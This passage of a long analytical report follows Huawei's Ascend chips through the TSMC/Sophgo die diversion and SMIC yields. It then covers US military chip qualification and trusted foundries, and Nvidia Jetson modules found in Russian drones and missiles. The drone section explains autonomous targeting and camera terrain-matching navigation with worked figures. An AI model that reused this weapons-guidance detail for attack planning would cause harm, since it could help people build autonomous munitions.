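Each core has a matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and one or two vector units for the remaining steps. CSET suspects that the old core's single vector unit slowed the matrix unit down. Huawei therefore seems to have used the forced redesign to fix this weakness as well as to suit the new factory.

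A chip's peak speed is the number of operations each core performs per clock tick, multiplied by the number of cores and the number of ticks per second. CSET counts 8,704 operations per tick for a 910B core. The 910B3, a mid-range model with 20 cores at 1.8 gigahertz, reaches 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 billion, or about 313 trillion operations per second. With 32 cores at the same clock speed, it would reach about 501 trillion but use more power.

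Half of the increase from 320 to 400 trillion comes from a faster clock and a quarter from the extra vector units. The last quarter comes from a change in accounting, because Huawei had not counted the vector units in the older chip's total. Counted the same way, the 910B is about 1.2 times as fast as the 910. Over a similar period, Nvidia and AMD both tripled the speed of their accelerators. Per square millimetre of the main die, the 910B is about a fifth slower than the 910, though some of its extra area went to memory.

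To explain the missing cores, CSET suggests that Huawei either had to switch some off because SMIC's process produced so many defects, or left them out to get a smaller die and more chips from each wafer. Die photographs make the second explanation unlikely, since they show a considerably larger die. Tom's Hardware thought the die most likely grew because SMIC packs transistors less densely than TSMC. However, this comparison assumes that SMIC made the photographed 910B, and many 910Bs turned out to contain dies from TSMC.

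### The dies that came through Sophgo

In autumn 2024, the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die in it (Claims Journal, 2025). The die matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, according to two unnamed sources in The Japan Times (2025). Sophgo denied acting as an intermediary, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were at 7 nm or below and could be used for AI.

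Estimates of the number of dies vary. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them by then. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put the figure at nearly 3 million in The Japan Times. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of more than 2.9 million.

TSMC dies were attractive because most of the dies SMIC made were defective. The yield of a process is the share of dies on a wafer that work properly. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield for the 910B at about 20% in early 2025, or 16 good dies out of 80. Nvidia's yield was about 41.5% when it moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC had reached about 40%, but CSIS's sources disputed this. CSIS suggests that the 40% figure may include chips that work at reduced speed.

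At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 180,000 wafers to produce 2.9 million good dies. It was making about 20,000 wafers a month on its 7 nm line, so this would have taken the line's entire output for nine months, and Huawei also needed the line for phone processors. The yield was hard to improve because SMIC was short of the American machines that find and measure defects, and because low output gave its engineers fewer wafers to learn from.

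Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate quoted by TechPowerUp. That is roughly $170 per die before memory and packaging, a tiny fraction of the price of a finished accelerator.

Most of the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 probably used these dies. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the later 910C. Because a 910C contains two dies, these units needed around 2 million dies before packaging losses, fewer than the estimated 2.9 million. TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis wrote that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained them. SMIC also made some Ascend dies, and too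 few chips have been dismantled to establish each manufacturer's exact share.

In light of the Sophgo affair, the move seems to have taken longer than CSET's two years. CSET counted the time until a new chip appeared in Huawei's documents, and assumed that SMIC was making it. Producing the chip in volume took much longer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of that year, more than five years after TSMC stopped.

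Huawei may have kept using TSMC even then. Patel and colleagues believed that shell companies were still getting other Huawei chips made there, including a server processor on a 5 nm process. Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that in November 2026 new US rules stopped foundries from relying on a customer's own account of a chip's performance.

### From the 910C to the 950

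Huawei designed the 910C to be a faster accelerator without needing a better factory process. It joins two 910B dies in one package, which brings its peak to about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly 80% of an Nvidia H100, according to TrendForce. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that in practice the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in inference and was unattractive for training. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million good dies, at two dies each, would have made about 750,000 working accelerators.

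Software was part of the difficulty. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, and its design reflects that. It again has two main dies, but each measures about 400 mm² instead of 666. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to raise the yield. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die has none is approximately

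yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. A 20% yield on a 6.66 cm² die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same rate, a 4 cm² die would have a yield of about 38%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, roughly 133 instead of 80, so the number of good dies would rise from 16 to about 50. These are only illustrative figures, as SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process whose defect rate may be quite different.

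In exchange, Huawei accepted a slower chip. The think tank CFR pointed out that, under Huawei's published plan, the 2026 chip would be less powerful than the company's best existing one. The 950DT, the version with faster memory, has similar memory bandwidth to the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, but performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second.

Epoch AI identifies the 950DT's process as SMIC's N+3, which TechInsights had already found in a Huawei phone processor. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that N+3 would yield too poorly for large AI chips. By November, the first computing cluster built on the 950DT was running in southern China, at a cost of about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). So the chip works, although a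 single cluster is little evidence of how many dies SMIC discards.

Patel and colleagues concluded in 2025 that high-bandwidth memory had become a tighter limit for Huawei than production of the main dies, because Chinese companies had relied on stockpiles of foreign memory and were only starting to make their own. Huawei also redesigned its chips around this shortage. The other version of the 950, the 950PR, probably uses slower, more plentiful memory and has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells it for the part of inference in which the model processes the user's input, which depends less on memory speed.

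Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips would still be 910Cs, and Epoch AI's model assumes that Huawei uses up its stock of TSMC dies during the year.

Huawei has since brought forward its next chip, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). But it cut the largest system planned for the 960 from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that capacity was too tight to meet demand even within China, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). A year earlier, he had repeated a forecast that China would trail in chip manufacturing for "a very long time", as TahawulTech reported.

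### What a state at war could expect

A large, skilled design team can move a chip to another factory if a foundry is willing to make it, but the team must either design for both factories in parallel from the start or spend at least a year and a half on the move. Intel's and Huawei's chips also needed more silicon for the same performance than chips made on the better process would have. Apple gave up very little because its two foundries had about equally advanced processes.

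A government could find the move easier than a company would, because it could accept a lower yield. Companies need high yields to sell chips at a profit and in large numbers, while an armed force may want only a few thousand. At 16 good dies per wafer, 1,000 wafers, or about a day and a half of SMIC's 7 nm output in early 2025, would supply 16,000 dies. A country that needs processors for a few hundred radars could therefore manage with a poor yield that would be a serious problem if it wanted to fill data centres.

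In other respects these cases probably make a wartime move look too easy. All three companies owned the logic description and employed the people who had written it. A state that had seized or stolen a finished layout would have neither, and these cases can't be used to estimate how long it would need to move the design. Huawei also had five years of peace to buy what it lacked. SMIC's lithography machines came from the Netherlands and much of its other equipment from the United States, while Huawei's memory came largely from South Korea. A blockade could stop such purchases at once, and an attack could destroy the factory or scatter its engineers.

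A team that started in late 2026 and used AI agents might finish the new layout sooner than Huawei did. It would still need a factory with a working process, which Huawei waited longer for than the new design.

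## What chips designed for the military have required

Most military equipment runs on commercial chips. Only about 2% of the US Defense Department's chips come from trusted suppliers, companies it has accredited to make sensitive parts, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The department pays for a custom design when no commercial chip meets its needs, and auditors have followed some of those projects for years.

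One of the best-documented military chips is a receiver chip for M-code, an encrypted GPS signal that is harder to jam or fake than older ones. US forces may need up to a million M-code receivers for about 700 weapon systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026). Defense One (2024) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, wrote that the first generation of receiver cards needs specially designed chips, with "no potential for an off-the-shelf replacement". Three companies received contracts for the chips and cards in 2012. As of July 2026, the Air Force expected to finish testing the cards for ships and aircraft in fiscal 2027.

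China and Russia publish no comparable audits, so the evidence here comes from the United States. Heat and radiation affect Chinese and Russian chips in the same way as American ones, but the costs and delays may be quite different.

### Heat, cold and shock

The traditional military temperature range is −55 to 125 °C, wider than the −40 to 85 °C of an industrial Jetson Orin module. Intel's Starfire, a space processor for the US government, covers the full range, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* (2026).

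Hot transistors leak more current, and designers often accept a lower clock speed so that the chip works across its whole temperature range. Repeated heating and cooling can also crack the joints between silicon, solder and plastic, because these materials expand by different amounts. Many military chips have sealed ceramic packages, which expand about as little as silicon does and keep moisture out.

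A guided artillery shell can accelerate at more than 10,000 times the force of gravity when fired. The silicon in its chips is light and stiff enough to survive very high acceleration, but wires, solder joints and circuit boards may break. Engineers protect them by shortening the wires, supporting the board and filling the housing with hard resin. They can do much of this to a commercial chip after buying it.

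### Radiation

Radiation damage is harder to prevent after manufacture. Some of it builds up slowly. Radiation passing through a chip's insulating layers knocks electrons loose, and some of the positive charge left behind stays trapped. This charge shifts the voltage at which nearby transistors switch, or lets current leak through them when they should be off.

Engineers measure the accumulated exposure, called the total dose, in rads. The RAD750's limit of one million rads is roughly 2,000 times the dose that would kill most people. To reach such limits, a manufacturer can alter its process so that the insulators trap less charge, and designers can put guard rings around sensitive transistors to intercept leaking current. The very thin gate insulators in modern processes already trap little charge.

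Radiation can also disturb a chip instantly. A single fast particle leaves a trail of electric charge through the silicon, and if a memory cell collects enough of it, the stored bit flips, which engineers call a single-event upset. The charge needed is roughly the cell's capacitance multiplied by its voltage, and both have fallen as transistors have shrunk. As Tom's Hardware notes, leading-edge chips are therefore more prone to flipped bits. Shielding helps little, since the most energetic particles pass through any thickness of metal a satellite could reasonably carry.

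Designers have several defences against flipped bits:

- **Hardened cells.** An ordinary memory cell holds its bit at two points in the circuit, each of which keeps the other in place. One common hardened cell uses four points, so that the others restore any one that a particle disturbs. It takes about twice as many transistors, and it can still fail if one particle hits two points at once.
- **Error-correcting codes.** The chip stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. It can then correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. It also has to reread its memory regularly, before a second error joins the first.
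- **Redundancy.** The chip does the same calculation in three copies of a circuit and takes the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1 in 1,000, that is about 3 in a million. The circuit needs more than three times the area and power.

A particle can also switch on an unintended path between the power supply and ground. This fault, called latch-up, can burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Some manufacturers prevent it by building the transistors on a layer of insulator, which removes the path.

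A nuclear explosion sends a burst of radiation through every transistor at once, so running three copies of a circuit and taking the majority output does not protect against it. Designers of chips for nuclear conditions can add a detector that briefly shuts the circuits down and restarts them from protected memory.

### How a chip qualifies

Manufacturers have to demonstrate all of this on real chips. Most of the tests in the table come from MIL-STD-883, the US military's test standard for microcircuits. The conditions are typical, and each programme can set its own.

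| Test | Typical conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in, on every chip | Powered at 125 °C | 160 hours, or 240 for space parts |
| Life test, on a sample | Powered at 125 °C | 1,000 hours, or six weeks |
| Temperature cycling | 100 cycles between −65 and 150 °C | Several days |
| Mechanical shock | 1,500 times gravity for half a millisecond | Less than a day |
| Total dose | Gamma rays at 50 to 300 rads a second | 1 to 6 hours for a million rads, often followed by a week of heating and a new test |
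| Single-event effects | Heavy ions from a particle accelerator | Hours or days in the beam, after a wait for a place |

Some analogue parts degrade more when the radiation dose arrives slowly, as it does in orbit. At a hundredth of a rad per second, a test to 100,000 rads takes 116 days. Manufacturers also have to prepare test boards, sample several production batches and study any failures, so qualifying a chip usually takes several months to a year. If they have to change the design, they must repeat the tests.

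Testing the finished equipment takes far longer. The M-code card for ground vehicles completed its field evaluation in September 2021, nine years after the contracts, according to GAO's *GPS Modernization*. The card for ships and aircraft met its technical requirements in 2023, but in later tests it received encrypted information on only one of two channels. It was also less accurate than required when the Army tried it in the Gray Eagle drone. The Army requested and received a looser requirement, and the Air Force colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that "it turned out we didn't actually need something better."

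The National Academies mainly blame administration for the delays to the jam-resistant GPS project. They say engineers designed the chip quickly, but officials then spent years justifying the use of American factories that were not the most advanced available. GAO's audits also found engineering problems. The chip for the second generation of cards used more power than its designers expected, so in August 2023 the Pentagon relaxed the requirements this affected, including battery life. One of the three contractors left that autumn. The other two sent their designs to the factory in February and May 2024, about four years after the programme began, and officials were anxious to avoid a second version of the prototype chip.

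### Decades of supply

A new weapon system can take 15 years or more to develop and may then serve for decades, but commercial chipmakers replace their products much sooner. The Pentagon can buy an old chip only while some factory still runs the process used to make it, so it often has to buy a lifetime's supply at once.

It did this with the first M-code chip before most of the receivers were in service. In September 2021, DLA Land and Maritime's *End-of-Life Buy* (2021) announced the final purchase and gave a month for responses. (DLA is the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces.) The military services had to estimate how many chips they would need for years to come. GAO reported that the stock was supposed to last until about 2028, and that the Pentagon changed this to 2030 in August 2024. Officials warned that demand from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle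 East could use it up sooner. GlobalFoundries, the only manufacturer, had made more chips than the order required, and DLA was trying to buy the extras. The services were also removing older GPS cards from retired equipment for reuse.

The Pentagon also has a small chip factory in California, run by its chip agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity. Between January 2014 and July 2019, the agency spent $32.4 million maintaining the factory and produced five lots of wafers for customers, or about $6.5 million per lot. The National Academies say that even this may be a modest price if it keeps an important older weapon working.

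### Secrecy and tampering

GAO director Mak (2015) told Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that the Pentagon's strategy for sensitive chips has two security aims. Integrity means keeping malicious content out of the chip, and confidentiality means keeping critical information from getting out. An enemy who altered a design at the factory could make a weapon fail on command, and one who only copied it could learn how to jam a radio or imitate its signals.

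To become a trusted supplier, a company needs security clearances for its site and for staff. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD’s Trusted Foundry Program?* reports that a trusted factory may process military and commercial wafers on the same line but separates parts of the work on military orders. Accreditation also covers design houses, mask makers and packaging companies, because someone could steal or alter a design at any of these stages.

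Another proposal is to split the manufacturing. An overseas factory would make the transistors, and a trusted American one would add the metal wiring, so the overseas factory would never have the complete circuit. But the companies running the two factories might have to share confidential process data, and the wiring plant that the Pentagon was building in 2018 could only handle processes down to 90 nm.

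Military chips need protection after delivery too, since weapons get lost and captured. A receiver card for an encrypted signal must be designed so that an enemy engineer who takes it apart cannot extract its secrets.

### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

The US government first tried to secure its supply of chips by owning a factory, which it built at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Maryland in 1990. Upgrading the factory became too expensive, and the agency eventually closed it. In 2003, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a new strategy, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and the NSA established the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004, with IBM as the only supplier of leading-edge chips.

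In 2006, the programme began accrediting companies with older processes. There were 64 trusted suppliers by August 2014, but industry officials told GAO that customers made little use of any except IBM, because the others lacked its technology. Then IBM decided to leave chip manufacturing. GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investor, completed its purchase of IBM's factories in July 2015. Mak told Congress that there was no near-term alternative to them. She criticised the Pentagon for relying on a single supplier ten years after its own advisers had warned about the problem.

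Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that officials hoped to use several leading-edge factories by 2019. But in August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process because it doubted that the cost would pay off. This left military customers with secure American production only down to 14 nm. Michael Fritze of the Potomac Institute told Semiconductor Engineering that this was not an immediate crisis, since most military systems used older parts, but that the military would need access to newer processes for AI hardware.

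In May 2020, a senior Pentagon research official said the trusted foundry method of buying custom chips had failed. He wanted to use commercial factories and rely on evidence that the chips were sound. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022 that this change was behind schedule.

GlobalFoundries therefore remained essential. In 2023, it gained accreditation for its factory in Malta, New York, where it makes 12 nm chips. That September, it announced a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion (Shen, *GF secures US$3.1 billion, 10-year contract from US government*). The first award was only $17.3 million.

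The Pentagon doesn't have to spend up to the new contract's ceiling, which averages $310 million a year, and past purchases suggest that it may spend much less. The Defense Microelectronics Activity bought just over $400 million of chips from trusted suppliers in fiscal 2020 to 2024, or about $80 million a year, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). However, the agency's purchases may not include everything that weapon makers bought themselves.

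### Intel and secure production in 2026

The Pentagon has meanwhile helped Intel develop a more advanced alternative. From 2021 to July 2026, the RAMP-C programme prepared 18A, Intel's newest process in production, for outside designers. Participants included Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, the government paid some of them to make test chips with an unfinished process design kit, which they would not normally have done. In the last phase, Intel supported the tape-out and testing of early prototypes of military products.

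Production is supposed to follow under Secure Enclave, a programme worth up to $3 billion that the Pentagon oversees. The programme aims to create production capacity specifically for military needs (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). Intel has not named any military chip that has reached volume production on 18A, though it might have to keep such a chip secret. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* describes the GlobalFoundries plant in Malta as the most advanced trusted foundry producing military chips at scale. It predicts that Secure Enclave will meet only part of the military's need for AI chips.

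A factory's location in the United States does not guarantee that the military can use its chips. Intel's *Advancing microelectronics for aerospace, defense, and government* (2026) recommends a 12 nm process for uses including "cost-sensitive defense electronics". Intel developed the process with the Taiwanese foundry UMC and runs it in Arizona, but according to a footnote, it is not eligible for US defence applications.

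Intel's commercial position matters to the Pentagon because military orders can't support a leading-edge factory. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry division earned only $293 million of its $5.8 billion revenue from outside customers and had an operating loss of $2.1 billion. Tom's Hardware reported in July that Intel's 18A process was not expected to reach normal industry yields until 2027. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Intel announced its first outside customer for the 18A family in November, without naming it. The deal is encouraging for the Pentagon, but IBM and GlobalFoundries also had commercial customers when they gave up advanced manufacturing.

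### Small orders

The Pentagon has little influence over chipmakers because it buys so few chips. Fritze estimated in 2018 that military orders made up 1 or 2% of demand at the big foundries, and said that many companies saw the business as "an annoyance". Orders for radiation-hardened chips may be for only hundreds or thousands of units. Leading-edge factories make money by producing a few designs in huge numbers, so the military's small orders for many different designs suit them poorly. Mak found that the Pentagon's requirements had little influence on the market, and the National Academies reached a similar conclusion nine years later.

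A small order also makes each chip expensive, because the design cost is spread over fewer units. The table compares the design cost per unit for a hypothetical chip that costs $300 million to design with that for a $40 million design, roughly the estimate for a 28 nm chip. It leaves out manufacturing and testing.

| Units made | $300 million design | $40 million design |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $100,000 each | about $13,300 each |
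| 30,000 | $10,000 each | about $1,330 each |
| 3 million | $100 each | about $13 each |

The second-generation M-code programme is a real example. Breaking Defense cites an original estimate of $1.4 billion for developing the new chip and fitting it to a smaller card. Even spread across all one million receivers that US forces may need, that would be $1,400 each. The programme covers only munitions and hand-held receivers, so the cost per receiver is probably higher.

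AI could make chips much cheaper to design. In 2024, the National Academies suggested that AI and other tools might cut the number of engineers needed to design a complex chip from 300 or 400 to 30 or 40. If design costs also fell tenfold, the $300 million chip would cost $30 million to design, or $10,000 per unit for an order of 3,000. The armed forces could then afford many more designs of their own, though they would still have to test each one and secure its supply.

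Factory capacity is a smaller problem. The National Academies find it hard to imagine the Pentagon ever needing more than a small fraction of a commercial foundry's output. They suggest the government pay part of a factory's cost in return for priority access to the same share of its capacity in an emergency.

### Compromises

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to use an older process. Design and masks cost much less, and engineers already know how the process behaves under heat and radiation. This suits a chip that controls a valve or decodes a radio signal. A large radar gains more from a new process. Intel expects its 18A process, together with new circuit designs, to reduce the power of a radar's signal converter from 5 watts per channel to 1 watt, which would save 8,000 watts in a radar with 2,000 channels. A warship or aircraft designer might pay for an advanced chip to get that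 saving, though the power figures are Intel's projections for its own process.

The military can avoid most of the up-front cost of a custom chip by buying a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a commercial chip, and loading its own circuit into it. If each FPGA costs $2,000 more than a custom chip would cost to make, a $40 million custom design would pay for itself only after 20,000 units ($40 million ÷ $2,000), and many military orders are smaller.

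FPGAs also help with secrecy. In 2018, foundries in Taiwan made a large share of the FPGAs that the US defence industry used. A director at the manufacturer Xilinx told Semiconductor Engineering that this was acceptable because customers programmed the chips after manufacture, so the factory learned nothing about their designs. The factory could still tamper with the chip itself, and a blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries.

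FPGAs are slower than fixed chips and use more power. Radiation is also a more serious threat to many FPGAs, because the circuit's wiring depends on stored bits. A flipped bit can change what the circuit does, so the chip has to keep checking these bits and rewriting any that are wrong.

The Air Force is taking a similar approach for some of its M-code receivers. It is developing a card with a commercial chip that engineers can program to receive M-code and other navigation signals. GAO put the cost at $673 million and reported that initial production should start at the end of fiscal 2027. With the card, the Air Force would no longer depend on the dwindling stock of custom chips. But the card will use significantly more power, which some aircraft may be unable to supply. It must also pass a security review of how well it would protect its secrets if captured.

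Hardening a commercial chip saves another part of the design work. BAE Systems took this approach with the RAD750, partly because software already existed for the original IBM design. Starfire is a more ambitious example. Intel adapted it from its Panther Lake processors and paid for the work itself, according to *Intel introduced the new Starfire processor for space computing*. One version draws 10 watts and the other 35 watts, and the faster one performs up to 75 trillion simple operations a second, about a quarter of the top speed of the largest Jetson Orin. The RAD750 was built for control tasks and has no comparable capability.

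Starfire's main processor and AI unit use the 18A process, whose tiny transistors are vulnerable to bits flipped by radiation, so the chip's suitability for space depends heavily on its radiation tests. Intel was still running the tests when it announced the chip in July 2026 and expected to finish by the end of September, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Readies Starfire Space Processor for Onboard Satellite AI*.

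Designers can also divide a product into chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together in one package. A military customer might design only a radio chiplet and combine it with a commercial processor and memory. It could use the same radio chiplet in several weapons to spread the design cost over more units. Several customers can also share the cost of masks by putting their designs on the same wafer. Neither method removes the need to qualify the finished package, and packaging is a weak point for the United States. The Pentagon estimates that 98% of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing takes place outside the country.

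### Dedicated or commercial chips

The case for dedicated chips is strongest when the chip contains a secret or must survive conditions that no commercial customer faces. A programmable commercial chip can do some of these jobs, as the Air Force's new receiver shows, but it may need more power than a missile or hand-held radio can supply. Control over the design also lets the military decide what a dedicated chip protects and how it behaves when something fails.

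Supporters of commercial chips point out that chips designed for the military are often obsolete before they enter service. The National Academies argued in 2024 that as long as foreign companies led in manufacturing, the Pentagon could not get a chip that was both the most secure and the most advanced. The Academies wanted the Pentagon to accept more risk and follow commercial practice more closely. If Intel can make 18A chips securely and in volume, the Pentagon will have to sacrifice less performance for security.

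The two sides disagree partly about whether inspection can replace a trusted factory. A review led by the Air Force's chief scientist compared the Trusted Foundry programme with "quantifiable assurance", in which the Pentagon would check data from every stage of a chip's life. Commercial manufacturers already collect much of this data to control quality. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reported that the Trusted Foundry programme covers only fabrication, but gives greater confidence that classified information stays protected at that stage. Inspection can reveal that someone has altered a chip, but it can't make a copied design secret again. Since only a minority of the Pentagon's chips have classified designs, the review's conclusion that it should use both methods is sensible.

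Small, cheap weapons may not have room for a dedicated chip. The US Army plans to put M-code receivers in its crewed aircraft and in the Gray Eagle, a drone about the size of a light aeroplane. It told Breaking Defense that its smaller drones would need "other solutions" because of limits on size, weight and power.

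## Commercial chips recovered from weapons

Russian arms makers use cheap commercial computer modules to run AI in small weapons that have no room for a dedicated military chip. Investigators in Ukraine have recovered several of these modules from the wreckage of drones and, in 2026, of a cruise missile. Most of them belong to Nvidia's Jetson family.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency lists foreign parts recovered from weapons in a public database called War & Sanctions. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, by the lawyer Jackson (2026), counted 6,377 component records there in November 2026. Nine were for Nvidia parts, which came from several kinds of drone and one cruise missile.

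### How investigators trace a part

Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, described how investigators examine a recovered weapon in The Record's *Ukraine's drone whisperers*. They first note where it came down, who found it and what was happening nearby. Then they take it apart screw by screw and photograph each component until they can read its markings. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) reports that CAR documented almost 800 intact components in one Kh-69 cruise missile.

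The markings on a chip usually identify the maker and often the week and year of manufacture. CAR sends the maker a trace request with the photographs and the circumstances of the find, as WTTL's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing* describes. The maker can then look up which distributors received chips from that batch. Spleeters said diversion usually happens later in the supply chain, when a large distributor sells to a smaller regional one or to an intermediary. When the same names appear in several traces, investigators can map a procurement network.

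Date codes also show how quickly a supply network gets parts into weapons. CAR found that a Shahed drone Ukraine recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a Chinese voltage converter made in the second week of January. The part went from factory to combat in about three months, so it can't have come from an old stockpile.

Russia sometimes removes the markings from chips. An expert at Kyiv's forensic research institute told AFP that this makes little difference, because a weapon contains so many chips that enough readable ones remain (*Ukraine's forensics experts trace foreign origins of Russian arms*, 2024). Counterfeits are a bigger problem, because a brand cannot trace a fake part. CAR has confirmed with several brands that some parts with their logo are fakes.

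The finds are not a random sample. CAR's teams have documented well over 12,000 components since February 2022, but they see only part of what Ukraine recovers, and its condition varies greatly. A drone that fails to explode leaves much better evidence than one that hits its target. Each record describes a component that Russia may have put in one drone or in thousands, so Nvidia parts may not be rare in Russian weapons even though they account for only nine of 6,377 records.

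Ukraine is also a party to the war and wants its allies to tighten sanctions, so it has a reason to publicise Western parts and to describe the weapons as frighteningly capable. Outsiders can check a module's identity from a clear photograph, but it is much harder for them to check what the module did in flight.

### From aiming aid to target selection

The table lists the main finds. Ukrainian sources supplied almost all of the information in it.

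| Weapon | Nvidia module | First reports | Link to a human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 drone | Jetson TX2 | March 2023 | Controlled from the ground |
| V2U drone | Jetson Orin | June 2025 | Optional, over a mobile phone network |
| Geran-2 drone, MS001 variant | Jetson Orin | June 2025 | Radio modem |
| Molniya drone, AI version | Jetson Orin | Summer 2026 | None found |
| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | August 2026 | Unknown |

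The Lancet-3 is a loitering munition, a drone that can search an area for a target and then dive into it. In March 2023, Ukrainian outlets published photographs of a dismantled Lancet and identified a Jetson TX2, an older module than the Orin, and a Xilinx Zynq, a chip that combines an ordinary processor with rewirable logic. According to Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a programmer can use the Jetson to pick out likely targets in the camera image, send them to the operator and help the drone hit them accurately.

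Faragasso also says the Lancet can find and track objects autonomously, alone or in groups, but he describes a crew of two launching the drone and an operator controlling it from the ground. The photographs show which module was inside, but the stronger claims about autonomy come from press reports, so the safest reading is that the TX2 helped a person to aim.

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that Russia's V2U drone could search for and choose targets by itself. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine exposes Russian V2U drone tech and supply chain* reports that the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 with a Jetson Orin as the main processor. The drone had only one satellite navigation receiver. The agency took this as a sign that Russia was relying less on satellite signals because Ukraine jams them effectively. It believes the V2U navigates by comparing its camera images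 with stored photographs of the ground.

For this kind of terrain matching, someone loads aerial pictures of the route, with coordinates, before the flight. During the flight, the module matches distinctive features in the camera picture, such as a road junction or a bend in a river, to the same features in the stored pictures. A camera pointing straight down from 300 metres with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 346 metres wide (2 × 300 × tan 30°). If its pictures are 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 54 centimetres of ground. If a junction then appears 100 pixels to the left of where it should be, the drone is about 54 metres too far right and has to steer back.

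The V2U also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, which let a pilot watch the camera feed and steer. Because the drone could fly with or without a pilot, the hardware doesn't show how often it flew without one.

The same uncertainty applies to the MS001, an upgraded version of the Geran-2, Russia's copy of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone. On 19 June 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, published photographs of a Shahed with a Jetson Orin. The drone also had a radio modem that let an operator in Russia control it manually from up to 150 kilometres away, according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*.

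Five days later, military intelligence gave its analysis of the MS001 to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Litnarovych reports in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* that the agency found 97 foreign components, 65 of them American. An encoder turned the analogue camera signal into high-definition digital video, and the agency believed that the Jetson used this video to recognise targets and steer the last part of the attack. The agency had not confirmed that the drone could change its route in response to air defences.

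Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov made a bolder claim, calling the MS001 "a digital predator" that selects the most valuable target and adapts when it moves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. He published no software or flight data to support this, and a human pilot could just as well have controlled the final dive of a drone with a video encoder and a long-range modem.

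### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The evidence is better for the Molniya, a small attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane, because investigators could examine its software. *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors first shot down versions with AI in late June 2026. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) warned that conventional drone detectors might miss them. Many detectors pick up radio traffic between a drone and its pilot, and these drones produced none.

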